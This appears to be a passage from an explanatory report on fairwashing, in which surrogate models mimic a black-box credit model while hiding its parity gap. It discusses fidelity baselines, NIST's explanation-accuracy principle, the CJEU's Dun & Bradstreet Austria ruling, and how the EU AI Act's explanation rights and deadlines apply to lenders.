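A constant baseline would be especially useful in fairwashing studies, because a surrogate that gives everyone the same answer has a parity gap of zero. Aïvodji and colleagues' comparison with uncapped surrogates shows how much the cap reduced fidelity, but not how much a fairwashed surrogate improves on one with no rules. If a marketing model predicted "no" for 90% of customers, a surrogate that always said "no" would have 90% fidelity and no parity gap. A fairwashed surrogate with 96% fidelity would then achieve only 60% of the possible improvement over that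 baseline. It would still be a successful deception, but a less impressive one than the 96% figure suggests.

### What official standards and the law require

None of the main official texts in this area sets a minimum fidelity. In NIST's report, Phillips and colleagues propose four principles for AI systems that must be explainable. One principle, explanation accuracy, requires an explanation to correctly reflect why a system produced its output or how it works. This is separate from decision accuracy, since a system can make the right decision and explain it incorrectly. Phillips and colleagues leave the choice of measure open because a short explanation for the public will omit details that an expert needs.

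The principles also state, citing Lakkaraju and Bastani, that an explanation can imitate a model's predictions and still mislead. By that standard, the loan surrogate's 95% fidelity would be relevant evidence, but it would not show that the surrogate's rules give the lender's real reasons. However, the principles are a nonbinding proposal.

EU law is stricter about decisions made entirely by machine. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

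The court ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in her position to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because people can't easily understand either. The Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the actual result differed from the one it had reported to her. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) notes that such rulings also bind other national courts facing a similar issue.

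The judgment's reasoning has clear consequences for surrogates, although it doesn't mention them. The 50 people in group B whom the lender rejected but the four rules approve are in much the same position as the woman in Austria. Sending them the rules would not explain their rejections, however faithful the rules are on average. Even for the 400 rejected applicants whom the rules also reject, the lender would have to show that the rules reflect what its model did. A statement such as "we would have approved you with an income of 50,000" could satisfy the court, but the lender would need to test it on the black box, not the surrogate.

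An expert in the Austrian proceedings had proposed something close to a fidelity test. Dun & Bradstreet would disclose its formula and a list of scores the formula had produced in the six months before and after the woman's score, so that she could check whether the account was true. The Court of Justice did not make such a list a general requirement. It ruled that a company that says the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A regulator with that material could calculate much of the loan surrogate's report.

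The EU's AI Act adds requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, but most do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses.

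Article 86 of the Act also contains a right to an explanation. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, people seriously affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the right in the Austrian case, this one covers decisions in which a human also took part, but it doesn't specify how to measure an explanation's faithfulness.

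It is debatable whether people can already use Article 86. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* lists 2 August 2026 as the article's original starting date. The law firm Cuatrecasas writes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that the right already applies. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are postponed, so a lender could argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027.

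Technical standards might eventually specify how to test an explanation. In 2023, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the high-risk requirements, but the two bodies missed the August 2025 deadline. This delay is one of the stated reasons for the 2026 amendment to the Act. Following the standards will be voluntary, but it will be the easiest way for companies to know what regulators expect.

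The amendment may already make it easier for a lender to measure fidelity by ethnic group, which requires data on ethnicity that the GDPR protects as a special category. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias in exceptional cases. The European Parliament and Council extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems, where it is strictly necessary and subject to the same safeguards. A lender could argue that checking whether its surrogate hides a parity gap is part of detecting bias, although the amendment does not mention explanations in this context.
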